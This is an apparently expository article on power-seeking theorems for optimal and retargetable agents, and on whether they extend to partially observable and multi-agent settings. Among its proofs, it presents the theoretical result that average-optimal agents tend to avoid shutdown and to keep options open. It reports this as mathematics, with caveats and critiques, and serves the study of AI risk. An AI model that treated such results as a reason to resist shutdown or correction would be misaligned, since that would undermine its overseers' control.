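# Power-seeking theorems under partial observability and for teams of agents

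## Agents, teams and the question of keeping options open

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical result about which actions are optimal under many different goals. Typically, these theorems show that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, staying active and keeping options open is optimal for more goals than giving options up. The theorems grew out of an informal argument in AI safety. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that capable artificial agents would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their final goals, because survival and resources are useful for nearly any goal. Sceptics replied that the argument attributes human drives to machines. A theorem can settle part of that dispute because it proves a precise claim about a defined class of models.

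The central result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. It covers only a single agent that makes all the decisions and sees the complete state of its environment. Many real systems meet neither condition. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists applications that include robot football, networks of surveillance sensors, and routers that each choose a neighbour for every packet. Whether anything like the theorem holds for such teams depends on the models' exact assumptions.

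### One agent that sees everything

For a robot in a house, a state describes everything that affects what happens next: where the robot is, how much charge it has, and which doors are open. At each time step the robot picks an action from a finite list, and the house moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. This is the "Markov" property. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or, in some versions, to each pair of state and action) and so defines what counts as doing well. If the robot also sees the full state at every step, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

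A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, it can be a table from states to actions, since the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

Rewards arrive over time, so they have to be combined into a total. One way is to sum them over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The other is to discount them, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a policy is its expected total, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

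### One agent with a camera

Now suppose the robot has to push a table out of a room with two doors. One is open and the other shut, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The robot cannot see the doors directly, but it has a camera that indicates the correct door with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2.

This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. States, actions and rewards are as before, but after each step the agent receives an observation, drawn with probabilities that depend on the state, which may not reveal the state itself. A robot that does not know the state cannot use a table from states to actions, so its policy has to be based on the record of its observations and actions so far.

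A single agent can compress that record into a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. If the camera indicates the left door, the probability that the left door is open rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second, independent look with the same result raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The agent can do as well by acting on its current belief as it could with the full record.

### Two robots and no radio

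In the two-robot version of the example, the table is too heavy for one robot, so a robot stands at each end. Each has its own camera, the cameras err independently, and the robots have no radio. The table goes through if both robots push towards the open door, hits the door if both push towards the shut one, and jams if they push in different directions.

The model for this situation is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and colleagues define it as a set of agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a probability distribution for the initial state, and a horizon. At each step every agent acts, and the combination of their actions (the joint action) determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation but not the others'. The whole team shares a single reward function. Wu, Zilberstein and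 Chen (2012), in *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, likewise give all agents an identical reward, so the robots have no conflict of interest and any trouble they have comes from the limits on what they can observe.

Each robot chooses its actions based on its local history, which is the sequence of observations it has received and actions it has taken. A joint policy consists of one policy per robot, each mapping that robot's local histories to its actions. Robot 1's choice can depend on what its own camera has recorded, but not on anything that only robot 2's camera has recorded.

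Oliehoek and colleagues treat the missing radio as a separate problem from poor eyesight, and the table-moving example shows why. The cameras disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and pooling the two pictures then leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. In those cases a radio would not tell the robots which door is open, but it would let them push the same way. Without it, they jam the table whenever the cameras disagree and each robot follows its own. Using the team's belief doesn't solve this, because a robot would need the other's observations and actions to compute it, and it has no access to them during execution.

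The lack of communication applies only to execution. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that someone works out the joint policy beforehand, with access to the entire model, and then gives each agent its part. The robots can therefore follow any prearranged rule, such as "always push left", that each can carry out from its own local history. Because the agents' policies are chosen together, it also makes sense to speak of an optimal joint policy.

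*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that a Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and that a POMDP whose observations always reveal the state is in effect an MDP. A theorem proved for every Dec-POMDP would therefore also hold for POMDPs and MDPs. The known theorem is for MDPs, the simplest of the three models, and does not necessarily extend to the other two.

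Even small teams have many joint policies. A standard test problem has two agents in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can listen or open either door, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Over three steps an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. With three actions available at each, that makes 3^7 = 2,187 deterministic policies per agent and about 4.8 million joint policies. This number is finite, and Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal. Finding an optimal policy is NEXP-complete, which makes it provably intractable in general, and for an infinite horizon *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes exact solution as undecidable. The theorems can still describe an optimal joint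 policy, because one exists whether or not any real designer could compute it.

### Outcome lotteries

The theorems need a common format for the consequences of policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) represent these consequences as outcome lotteries. Given a fixed list of outcomes, an outcome lottery is a vector whose entries give the probability of each outcome under some policy. The modeller decides what counts as an outcome, which could be a final state, a whole trajectory, or the receipt of some item.

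The table has three possible outcomes, listed in this order: *through the door*, *hits the shut door*, *jams*. If both robots follow their cameras, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and otherwise they disagree, so the lottery is (0.64, 0.04, 0.32). If both always push left, the table never jams but goes through only half the time. The comparison below adds a mixed arrangement and scores all three joint policies under two reward functions.

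| Joint policy | Outcome lottery | Expected reward if r = (10, −10, 0) | Expected reward if r = (10, 0, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their cameras | (0.64, 0.04, 0.32) | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Both always push left | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 5.0 |
| One follows its camera, the other pushes left | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 3.0 | −1.0 |

Each score is a dot product: multiply every probability by the matching reward and add up. For the first row, 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.32 × 0 = 6.0. The two reward functions contain the same three numbers and differ only in which of the two failures costs 10. That swap is enough to change the best joint policy, from trusting the cameras to ignoring them. (The other deterministic joint policies do no better in either column.)

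The same arithmetic works when rewards accumulate over time. A policy's expected discounted total reward can be computed by multiplying each state's reward by the discounted number of steps the policy is expected to spend there, then adding the results. Turner and colleagues collect these discounted counts in a vector f, the visit distribution, and write the policy's value as f · r. Suppose a robot spends step 0 in the hall and every later step at its charging dock, with γ = 0.9. The hall's entry in f is 1 and the dock's is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the reward is 0 for the hall and 2 for the dock, the value is 18. Multiplying the counts by 1 − γ gives (0.1, 0.9), whose entries sum to 1, so the result is again an outcome lottery.

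This calculation doesn't require the agent to see the state. Observations and local histories matter earlier, in working out which lottery each policy produces. Limits on information therefore change the set of available lotteries, but a reward function scores each lottery as before. A robot that could see the doors and move the table alone could achieve (1, 0, 0). With one camera, it could achieve (0.8, 0.2, 0). No joint policy gives the two robots either lottery.

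Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, whereas rewards in the Dec-POMDP literature usually depend on the joint action as well. The dot product still applies if the list of outcomes has an entry for every pair of state and joint action. But a longer list allows more ways of reassigning rewards among outcomes, and the theorems rely on counting those reassignments.

### What "most" counts

The theorem of Turner and colleagues compares two actions. Roughly, if the lotteries available after the first action include a relabelled copy of all those available after the second, then, under some side conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any given reward function make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. They also show that states with more options have, in most cases, at least as much POWER, their measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over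 a range of reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the 10 and is the best choice in two of them, while survival is better in the other four, so "most" rearrangements favour staying alive.

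The word "most" refers to a share of the reward functions considered, though it is easily misread as a statement about what a particular agent will probably do. An optimal agent that assigns 10 to death always goes straight to the ghost, even though two-thirds of the reward functions favor survival. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that the count gives every rearrangement equal weight, though a designer may be more likely to specify some than others.

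The distinction matters more for a team, because the observer and the robots can be ignorant of different things. The observer may not know the team's reward function. The robots don't know which door is open or what the other camera shows, but they are not uncertain about the goal, since the planner knew the reward function when choosing the joint policy. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that agents never observe the rewards they receive, but only because a reward could reveal information about the state.

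### How far the authors claim their results reach

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite MDPs, but acknowledge that most real-world tasks are partially observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalize and leave partially observable environments to future work. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies "tend to disempower other agents in the environment". That remark concerns bystanders and rivals more than teammates, but it does show a limit of a theory that models only one decision-maker.

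In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability, a weaker requirement on how choices respond to changes in the goal, and their main theorem does not assume a finite environment. Even so, they write that they "currently do not see how to apply that result" to, for example, partially observable processes with infinitely many states. The caveat does not cover finite POMDPs, and their definition of an outcome lottery does not mention what the agent observes. A larger omission, which they do not discuss, is teams whose members have different information. The decision procedures they analyse choose from a set of lotteries as a unit.

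*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also objects that the power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's decision situation, though it grants that there is some truth in the idea of power as a convergent goal. Turner has criticized his own work more bluntly. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier blog post on the MDP results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. This criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, but it would apply equally to a version for teams.

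Two questions about teams remain. Which of the theorems' assumptions fail when the choice is among joint policies, in which each member acts on its own local history? And what can one still prove without those assumptions?

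## How the theorem for fully observed environments is proved

Knowing what each assumption does in the original proof helps show which ones a team breaks. Turner and colleagues first turn an environment into a finite set of vectors, then count reward functions by swapping the entries of those vectors. The counting is short and assumes little about the agent. They need most of the assumptions to build the vectors.

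### From policies to vectors

The proof starts from an MDP with finitely many states and actions but no reward function. Each policy assigns an action to every state, so it is stationary, meaning that the agent takes the same action every time it returns to a given state.

The paper's running example, with simplified labels, begins at a fork with three exits. One leads to a dead end that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a hall and then to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1. The right exit leads to a hall and rooms R1 and R2 with the same layout, except that the agent can also stay in R2.

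For an agent that starts in L1 or R1 with γ = 0.9, the possible visit distributions f, in discounted steps, are:

| Start | Policy | Steps in L1 or R1 | Steps in L2 or R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Stay in L1 | 10 | 0 |
| L1 | Alternate between L1 and L2 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| R1 | Stay in R1 | 10 | 0 |
| R1 | Alternate between R1 and R2 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| R1 | Move to R2 and stay there | 1 | 9 |

F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from state s. F(L1) has two elements, F(R1) has three, and the set for the dead end has one. The optimal value at s is the largest dot product f · r over all f in F(s), so we can find a best policy by searching a finite list of vectors.

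To compare actions, the proof also uses F(s | a), the visit distributions of the policies that take action a at s. F(fork | left) has four elements because the agent can enter either room first and then either settle in L1 or alternate between the two rooms. F(fork | right) has six because the agent can also settle in R2, directly or after a step in R1.

Some of these vectors are never the only best choice. For example, the row for alternating between R1 and R2 is a weighted average of the other two rows for R1 (47% of the first and 53% of the last), so it can't score higher than both. Turner and colleagues call a vector non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every other vector, and write F_nd(s) for the set of these. On the left, alternating is non-dominated because it is strictly best when all the reward is in L2, where the agent cannot stay.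 For every reward function, the best score in F_nd(s) equals the best score in F(s), so the proofs can ignore the other vectors.

### Permutations, copies and orbits

A permutation φ of the states can rearrange the rewards in a reward function r or the visit counts in a visit distribution f. Applying φ to both leaves their dot product unchanged, so (φf) · (φr) = f · r, because each visit count is still multiplied by the same reward.

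The proof uses involutions, which are permutations that swap states in pairs and leave any others alone. Applying one twice restores the original order. A set B contains a copy of a set A if some involution turns A into a subset of B. In the example, swapping the two halls with each other, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns the four left-hand vectors into four of the six right-hand ones. No involution works in the other direction, because six different vectors cannot fit into a set of four.

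The match must be exact, and the same involution must work at every discount rate. If the right-hand rooms were one step further from the fork, their visit counts would have an extra factor of γ and the copy would fail. Differences in probability also break the match. If a move on the left succeeds with probability 0.90 and its counterpart on the right with probability 0.89, no reordering of entries turns (0.90, 0.10) into (0.89, 0.11), even though the two situations are practically identical.

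The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that permuting the states can produce from it. If there are eight states, each with a different reward, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A reward function that assigns 1 to a single state and 0 to the others has an orbit of only eight members, one for each state that could have the reward of 1.

B beats A "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions rank B strictly above A as rank A strictly above B. Ties don't count, and an equal split is enough.

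Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case. The results therefore do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal. If a distribution instead draws each state's reward independently from the same source, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so an inequality that holds "for most" must hold for that distribution.

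### The swap argument

Let A and B be finite sets of lotteries, and let best(A, r) be the highest expected reward of any lottery in A under the reward function r. Suppose the involution φ maps A to a subset of B, and best(A, r) > best(B, r). Then best(B, φr) > best(A, φr), where φr is the permuted reward function.

The reason is that B includes the copy of A. Under φr, that copy earns exactly what A earned under r, so best(B, φr) is at least best(A, r). Meanwhile, A earns under φr what its copy earned under r, because applying φ a second time undoes the first. Since the copy lies inside B, it earned at most best(B, r). Together:

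best(B, φr) ≥ best(A, r) > best(B, r) ≥ best(A, φr)

As an example, suppose an agent at the fork cares only about its long-run average reward, ignoring the dead end. Let the rewards be 4 in L1, 10 in L2, 6 in R1 and 1 in R2. The best plan on the left is to alternate, for an average of 7, and the best on the right is to stay in R1, for an average of 6, so going left is better. After the swap, the rewards are 6 in L1, 1 in L2, 4 in R1 and 10 in R2. Alternating on the right would now give the same average of 7 that the left gave before, but staying in R2 is better and gives 10. The best average on the left is now only 6, so the chain is 10 ≥ 7 > 6 ≥ 6.

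Because φ is one-to-one, the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many favour B as favour A.

This argument requires two fixed sets of lotteries and the freedom to permute the rewards. No step involves states, observations or how the agent produces a lottery.

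In Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, A contains one ending, death by ghost, and B contains two, the cherry and the apple. The involution swaps the ghost and the cherry.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best ending after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Apple |
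| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Apple |

The swap matches the two rows that favour death with the two that favour the cherry, which proves that at least as many rows favour survival as death. The swap exchanges the two apple rows with each other, and these also favour survival, bringing its total to four. A single involution can't guarantee this four-to-two margin, which comes from a second swap, of ghost and apple. Turner and Tadepalli later generalized the count to several swaps at once.

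The utilities 10, 10 and 0 can be arranged in only three ways. In two of them, death ties with the better fruit. In the third, death gets 0, so survival is better. Death is not strictly better in any of them.

### Why the other options have to stay put

So far the argument compares only A and B. Optimality is a stronger claim because it requires that no other available action be better, so a third option can make the count wrong.

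Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z, worth 10, 6 and 0 in some order. The agent can have x for certain, y for certain, or a fair coin toss between y and z. Swapping x and y shows that {y} contains a copy of {x}, and if these are the only two options, each is better in three of the six arrangements. But once the coin toss is available, x is the best choice in three arrangements, y in only two, and the coin toss in one.

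The pairing breaks when x is worth 6, y is worth 0 and z is worth 10. The coin toss between y and z is worth 5 on average, so x is best. After x and y swap values, y is worth 6, but the coin toss is now worth 8, so it beats y. The pairing fails because the swap turns a toss between y and z into a toss between x and z, which is not an available option.

Turner and colleagues rule this out by requiring the swap to map the set of remaining options onto itself. It may rearrange these options, but it must not turn any of them into something unavailable. The best score among them is then the same under r and φr, so if A matched or beat that score under r, B matches or beats it under φr. Options in B beyond the copy of A are exempt from the requirement because they can only help B.

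### POWER

Philosophers who hold a dispositional view of power treat it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. POWER gives this idea a number for each state of an MDP:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the optimal value, and the expectation E is taken over a distribution of bounded reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the remaining discounted total into an average per step.

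Turner and colleagues compute some POWER values for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent has only one future from the dead end, so the POWER there is the mean of a single draw, 1/2. It can move from R1 to the better of two rooms and stay there, so R1's POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws. L1's POWER is in between, because the agent can choose the better room on every odd-numbered step but has to be in L1 on the even ones. It equals (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

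For a far-sighted agent, only moves that are hard to reverse change POWER by much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only at the dead end, then the dead end has the maximum possible POWER, so the general result again uses orbits. By Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If F_nd(s) also includes an element outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

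The proof is the swap argument with averages in place of single scores. A comparison of POWER involves only two maxima, so the swap does not need to keep any outside options fixed.

Each such majority holds only for a single pair of states. For most distributions, the dead end has no more POWER than L1, and for most distributions, L1 has no more POWER than R1. The two majorities may contain different distributions, so it does not follow that most distributions agree with the whole ranking.

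### Comparing actions

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions a and a′ at a state s, given that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). It has two conclusions, each with its own side condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
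- If the agent can get from s to the states that lie beyond a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most distributions.

Both hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1.

Under the side condition on optimality, a policy that takes some third action at s never visits the states that the involution moves, so its visit distribution does not change. The running example meets both conditions because the agent cannot go back to the fork and can enter each wing only through that wing's own exit. Going right therefore tends to be optimal and to seek POWER.

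The right-hand wing also has a non-dominated plan, settling in R2, that has no counterpart on the left. This makes the tendency one-sided when γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if rewards are independent draws from the same continuous, bounded distribution, right is strictly more likely than left to be optimal. At γ = 0 the advantage disappears, because the agent considers only the next state's reward, and the two halls are equally likely to have the higher one.

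### The long run

Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries behind these two propositions as hard to satisfy. The copy has to reproduce whole journeys, step by step. For an agent that maximizes average reward, only the final pattern of visits matters. Turner and colleagues call this pattern a recurrent state distribution. It gives the long-run share of time spent in each state, and is formally the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1. Staying in R1 gives a share of 1 to R1, and alternating gives half to each room.

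Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets, D and D′, of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state visited under D or D′ is visited under any non-dominated distribution outside them. Then, for most reward functions, D contains an average-optimal distribution at least as often as D′. The reverse does not hold if D has a non-dominated distribution beyond the copy. Requiring separate states again keeps the swap from affecting the other options.

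Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place, a state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach another resting place with certainty, then average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the first, in the sense that they end up elsewhere for at least as many reward functions. If there is a third resting place, the reverse claim fails. The proof swaps the first resting place with one of the others. The two sets being compared, staying in the first resting place and all the alternatives, together cover every long-run pattern, so there are no other patterns for the swap to disturb.

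The result about shutdown follows from this corollary. A robot that tends not to end up idling in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, and the agent can reach other resting places, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

The theorem covers average reward, which differs slightly from using a discount rate γ of 0.99. POWER is continuous in γ, so if two states' POWER differs strictly in the limit as γ approaches 1, it also differs when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether a similar result holds for the probability that a policy is optimal.

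### When seeking POWER is a detour

The results on which actions tend to seek POWER and which tend to be optimal are separate, and an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with uniform random rewards in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, in the limit of a far-sighted agent. But north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, and north with probability 1/3. Going north gives the agent access to every non-dominated long-run pattern that going north-east does, but for most reward functions it is the longer route.

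A row of five rooms with doors that lock behind the robot gives the same effect. In each room the robot can stay or move on. With uniform random rewards and a long horizon, the first room has POWER 5/6, the expected maximum of five draws, and the second has 4/5. Staying in the first room therefore seeks more POWER than moving on, but the first room's POWER includes options that the robot can use only by leaving. Under a stationary policy, a robot that stays once stays forever, so staying is optimal only if the first room is the best of the five. Moving on is optimal with probability 4/5.

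The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for every reward function. It would be odd to say that someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though some policy chooses the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and a long horizon, an agent that acts at random has an effective POWER of 1/2 at the start. An agent that knows how to reach only the other three states has 3/4, and one that knows everything has 5/6. Their appendix defines a variant of POWER that averages over the policies an agent would find, but the main theorems use optimal policies.

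### Where the assumptions enter

The comparison of POWER after two actions depends on full observation, though this is easy to overlook. When an action has random results, the first part of Proposition 6.9 averages the POWER of the possible next states, which allows a separate best policy for each state. The proof then replaces these policies with a single one. This is valid in an MDP because a single stationary policy is optimal from every state.

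But suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, each with a lever. In one room the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing the lever up, and in the other for pushing it down. An agent that sees which room it is in can always get 1. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart gets 1/2 on average, whichever way it pushes. The average of the maximum rewards in the two rooms is still 1, but no policy available to that agent achieves it.

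| Step in the proof | Assumptions it uses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every policy as a table from states to actions | Full observation, stationary policies, one decision-maker | A single agent has to know the current state in order to look up its action |
| Consider only these tables | Full observation, finite state set, optimality | With finitely many states and actions, memory cannot raise the optimal value of an agent that sees the state |
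| Write a policy's value as f · r and search F(s) for the best vector | Finite state set | With finitely many actions as well, f has finitely many entries and F(s) finitely many elements |
| Ignore dominated vectors | Optimality | Dropping them leaves the maximum unchanged, but an agent that does not maximize might still choose one |
| Split F(s) by the action taken at s | Full observation, one decision-maker | The agent knows that it is at s, and its action alone settles which part applies |
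| Turn a win for A into a win for B | None of the five beyond finite sets of lotteries | The step needs only an involution that turns A into part of B |
| Count the orbit | Finite state set | Only a finite list of states has a finite number of permutations |
| Hold the other options in place | None of the five | This is a condition on the layout of the environment |
| Infer what the agent does from which lottery scores highest | Optimality | The agent has to choose a highest-scoring lottery |
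| Average POWER over random next states | Full observation, stationary policies, optimality, one decision-maker | One policy has to be the best response to every state that might come next |
| Pass to long-run averages | Finite state set, stationary policies | The long-run shares of time then exist for every policy |

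## The general version: choosing among lotteries over outcomes

Most of the proof's assumptions are used to turn an environment into a finite set of vectors, and the swap argument needs only the vectors. Turner later observed that the theorems hold whenever an agent has finitely many lotteries over outcomes, gives each outcome a number, and picks the lottery with the highest expected value, so they aren't specific to MDPs. He had expected extending them beyond full observation to be very hard, but worked out the basics in half an hour of conversation with John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher.

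The general statement involves three sets of lotteries. C contains every lottery the decision-maker could bring about. A and B are subsets of C, such as the lotteries still available after two different first moves. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, so a lottery's expected utility is a dot product, as before. C can be generated by an MDP or by a finite decision tree with choices and chance events, in which each strategy fixes a lottery over the final outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* bases its account of power on such trees.

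Extending the theorem beyond MDPs does not by itself answer its critics. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the 2021 model but expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions too.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent chooses the best lottery. They describe a decision-maker by a function f, where f(X | θ) is usually the probability that the decision-maker ends up with an outcome in the set X, given the parameter θ. The parameter is whatever someone can change to redirect the decision-maker, such as a utility function, the reward function supplied to a training algorithm, or a number on a dial. A value of θ favours one set of outcomes A over another set B if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ).

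By Definition 3.3, f is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ maps every setting θ that favours A to a setting φθ that favours B. Every orbit then contains at least as many settings that favour B as favour A, by the counting step of the swap argument.

The parameter θ need not be a goal in the ordinary sense. Suppose Pac-Man's parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and he runs into the ghost if it is 1 and escapes otherwise. Swapping 1 with 2 is enough to make him retargetable from death to survival. A player who picks one of the three endings at random is trivially retargetable too, because he never favours the one death over the two fruits. A player who always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the parameter has no effect on what he does.

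### Several permutations at once

Definition 3.5 strengthens the condition. A function f is n-retargetable from A to B if every orbit has permutations φ₁, …, φₙ such that, for each setting θ that favours A:

- all of φ₁θ, …, φₙθ favour B;
- all of them belong to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration;
- two different permutations never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points.

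By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. If k settings in an orbit favour A, φ₁ maps them to k different settings that favour B, φ₂ maps them to k others, and so on, so at least nk settings in the orbit favour B.

The second condition matters when Θ excludes some settings. If Θ contains only utility functions that rank the ghost first, every useful swap produces a utility function outside Θ, so the theorem does not apply.

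The need for the third condition is less obvious. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which the parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3, in some order, to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The function favours the ghost for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and the fruits for the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's turns every ghost setting into a fruit setting, but both swaps produce the same three fruit settings. There are therefore three fruit settings to the three ghost settings, not six.

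Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle even when each holds by a two-to-one majority, so they may not rank the outcomes. Suppose a dial has three positions, which give three outcomes the probabilities (1/6, 3/6, 2/6), (2/6, 1/6, 3/6) and (3/6, 2/6, 1/6). The first outcome is likelier than the second in two of the three positions, the second is likelier than the third in two, and the third is likelier than the first in two. Each of these comparisons satisfies Theorem 3.6 with n = 2.

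### Where n/(n+1) comes from

The n-to-1 ratio is often easier to read as a share. In an orbit, let a settings favour A and b favour B, with the rest tied. Theorem 3.6 gives b ≥ na, so a is at most b/n, and a + b is at most b(n + 1)/n. B's share of the untied settings, b/(a + b), is therefore at least n/(n + 1). Counting ties in B's favour can only raise this share, so B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. This lower bound is half if n = 1, two-thirds if n = 2, and 99% if n = 99.

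"At least as well" includes ties, which can make up most of the share. With Pac-Man's utilities of 10, 10 and 0, survival is strictly better than death in one of the three arrangements and ties with it in the other two.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes that every assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as any of its permutations. Under this assumption, the probability that B does at least as well as A is, like the share, at least n/(n + 1).

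### Counting copies

Checking retargetability directly requires working out what the decision-maker does at every setting. Turner and Tadepalli instead provide a test based on the options. In their Definition A.7, B contains n copies of A if there are involutions φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B and maps every other copy Bⱼ onto itself.

In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost with the cherry gives one copy of death, and swapping the ghost with the apple gives another. Neither swap affects the copy made by the other. In the row of five rooms with locking doors, the four later rooms contain four copies of staying in the first room, which gives the share of 4/5.

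The guarantee can be loose because copies come in whole numbers. If A has two certain outcomes and B has five, B contains two copies of A with one outcome left over, so the guaranteed share is 2/3. If all seven outcomes have different utilities, the best one is in B for 5/7 of the arrangements.

The third condition of Definition 3.5 holds because each permutation leaves the other copies unchanged, provided that relabelling the options and utilities together makes no difference to the decision-maker. Suppose θ′ and θ″ both favour A, and that φ₁θ′ and φ₂θ″ are the same setting, θ. The decision-maker then chooses from B₂ at θ with the same probability as it chooses from A at θ″. Applying φ₁ to θ gives θ′ and leaves B₂ unchanged, so the decision-maker also chooses from B₂ with this probability at θ′. But θ′ favours A over all of B, including B₂, so A is more probable at θ′ than at θ″. The same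 argument with θ′ and θ″ exchanged shows that A is more probable at θ″ than at θ′, which is a contradiction. So φ₁θ′ and φ₂θ″ cannot be the same setting.

### The whole choice set has to map onto itself

Besides the copies, Turner and Tadepalli require φᵢ·C = C for each of the n involutions. Each of these relabellings of the outcomes must map the full set of available lotteries to itself.

This is stricter than the side condition for optimal choice, which exempted the options in B beyond the copy of A because they could only help B. Extra options might have a different effect under other decision rules, so the general theorem has no such exemption. For a team, C would be the set of all lotteries that its joint policies can produce, including those produced by poor policies.

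One extra option can weaken the result, as a modified Pac-Man example shows. The player can still choose the ghost, the cherry or the apple for certain, but can now also take a gamble that yields the cherry or a bonus with equal probability. The bonus is a fourth outcome, available only through this gamble. Swapping the ghost and the apple leaves the gamble unchanged. Swapping the ghost and the cherry turns it into a gamble between the ghost and the bonus, which isn't available to the player. Only one of the two involutions now satisfies the condition, so the guarantee falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

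The two-to-one majority disappears when the gamble is added. For example, the utilities 10, 6, 1 and 0 can be arranged in 24 ways. Without the gamble, death is best in 8 arrangements and a fruit in 16. With the gamble, death is still best in 8, but a fruit is best in 14 and the gamble in 2.

### Seven decision rules

Proposition A.11 applies the test to seven rules for choosing from a finite set C. Under each rule, if B contains n copies of A and each involution maps C onto itself, at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit favour B as favour A.

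Two of the rules are versions of optimal choice. One records only whether a set contains a best lottery, and the other has the agent choose at random among the best. An anti-rational agent chooses the worst lottery. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each lottery with probability proportional to e^(expected utility/T), where a higher temperature T makes its choices more random. Another agent draws k lotteries at random and takes the best of them. A satisficer chooses at random among all lotteries whose expected utility reaches a threshold. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of the lotteries, ranked by expected utility.

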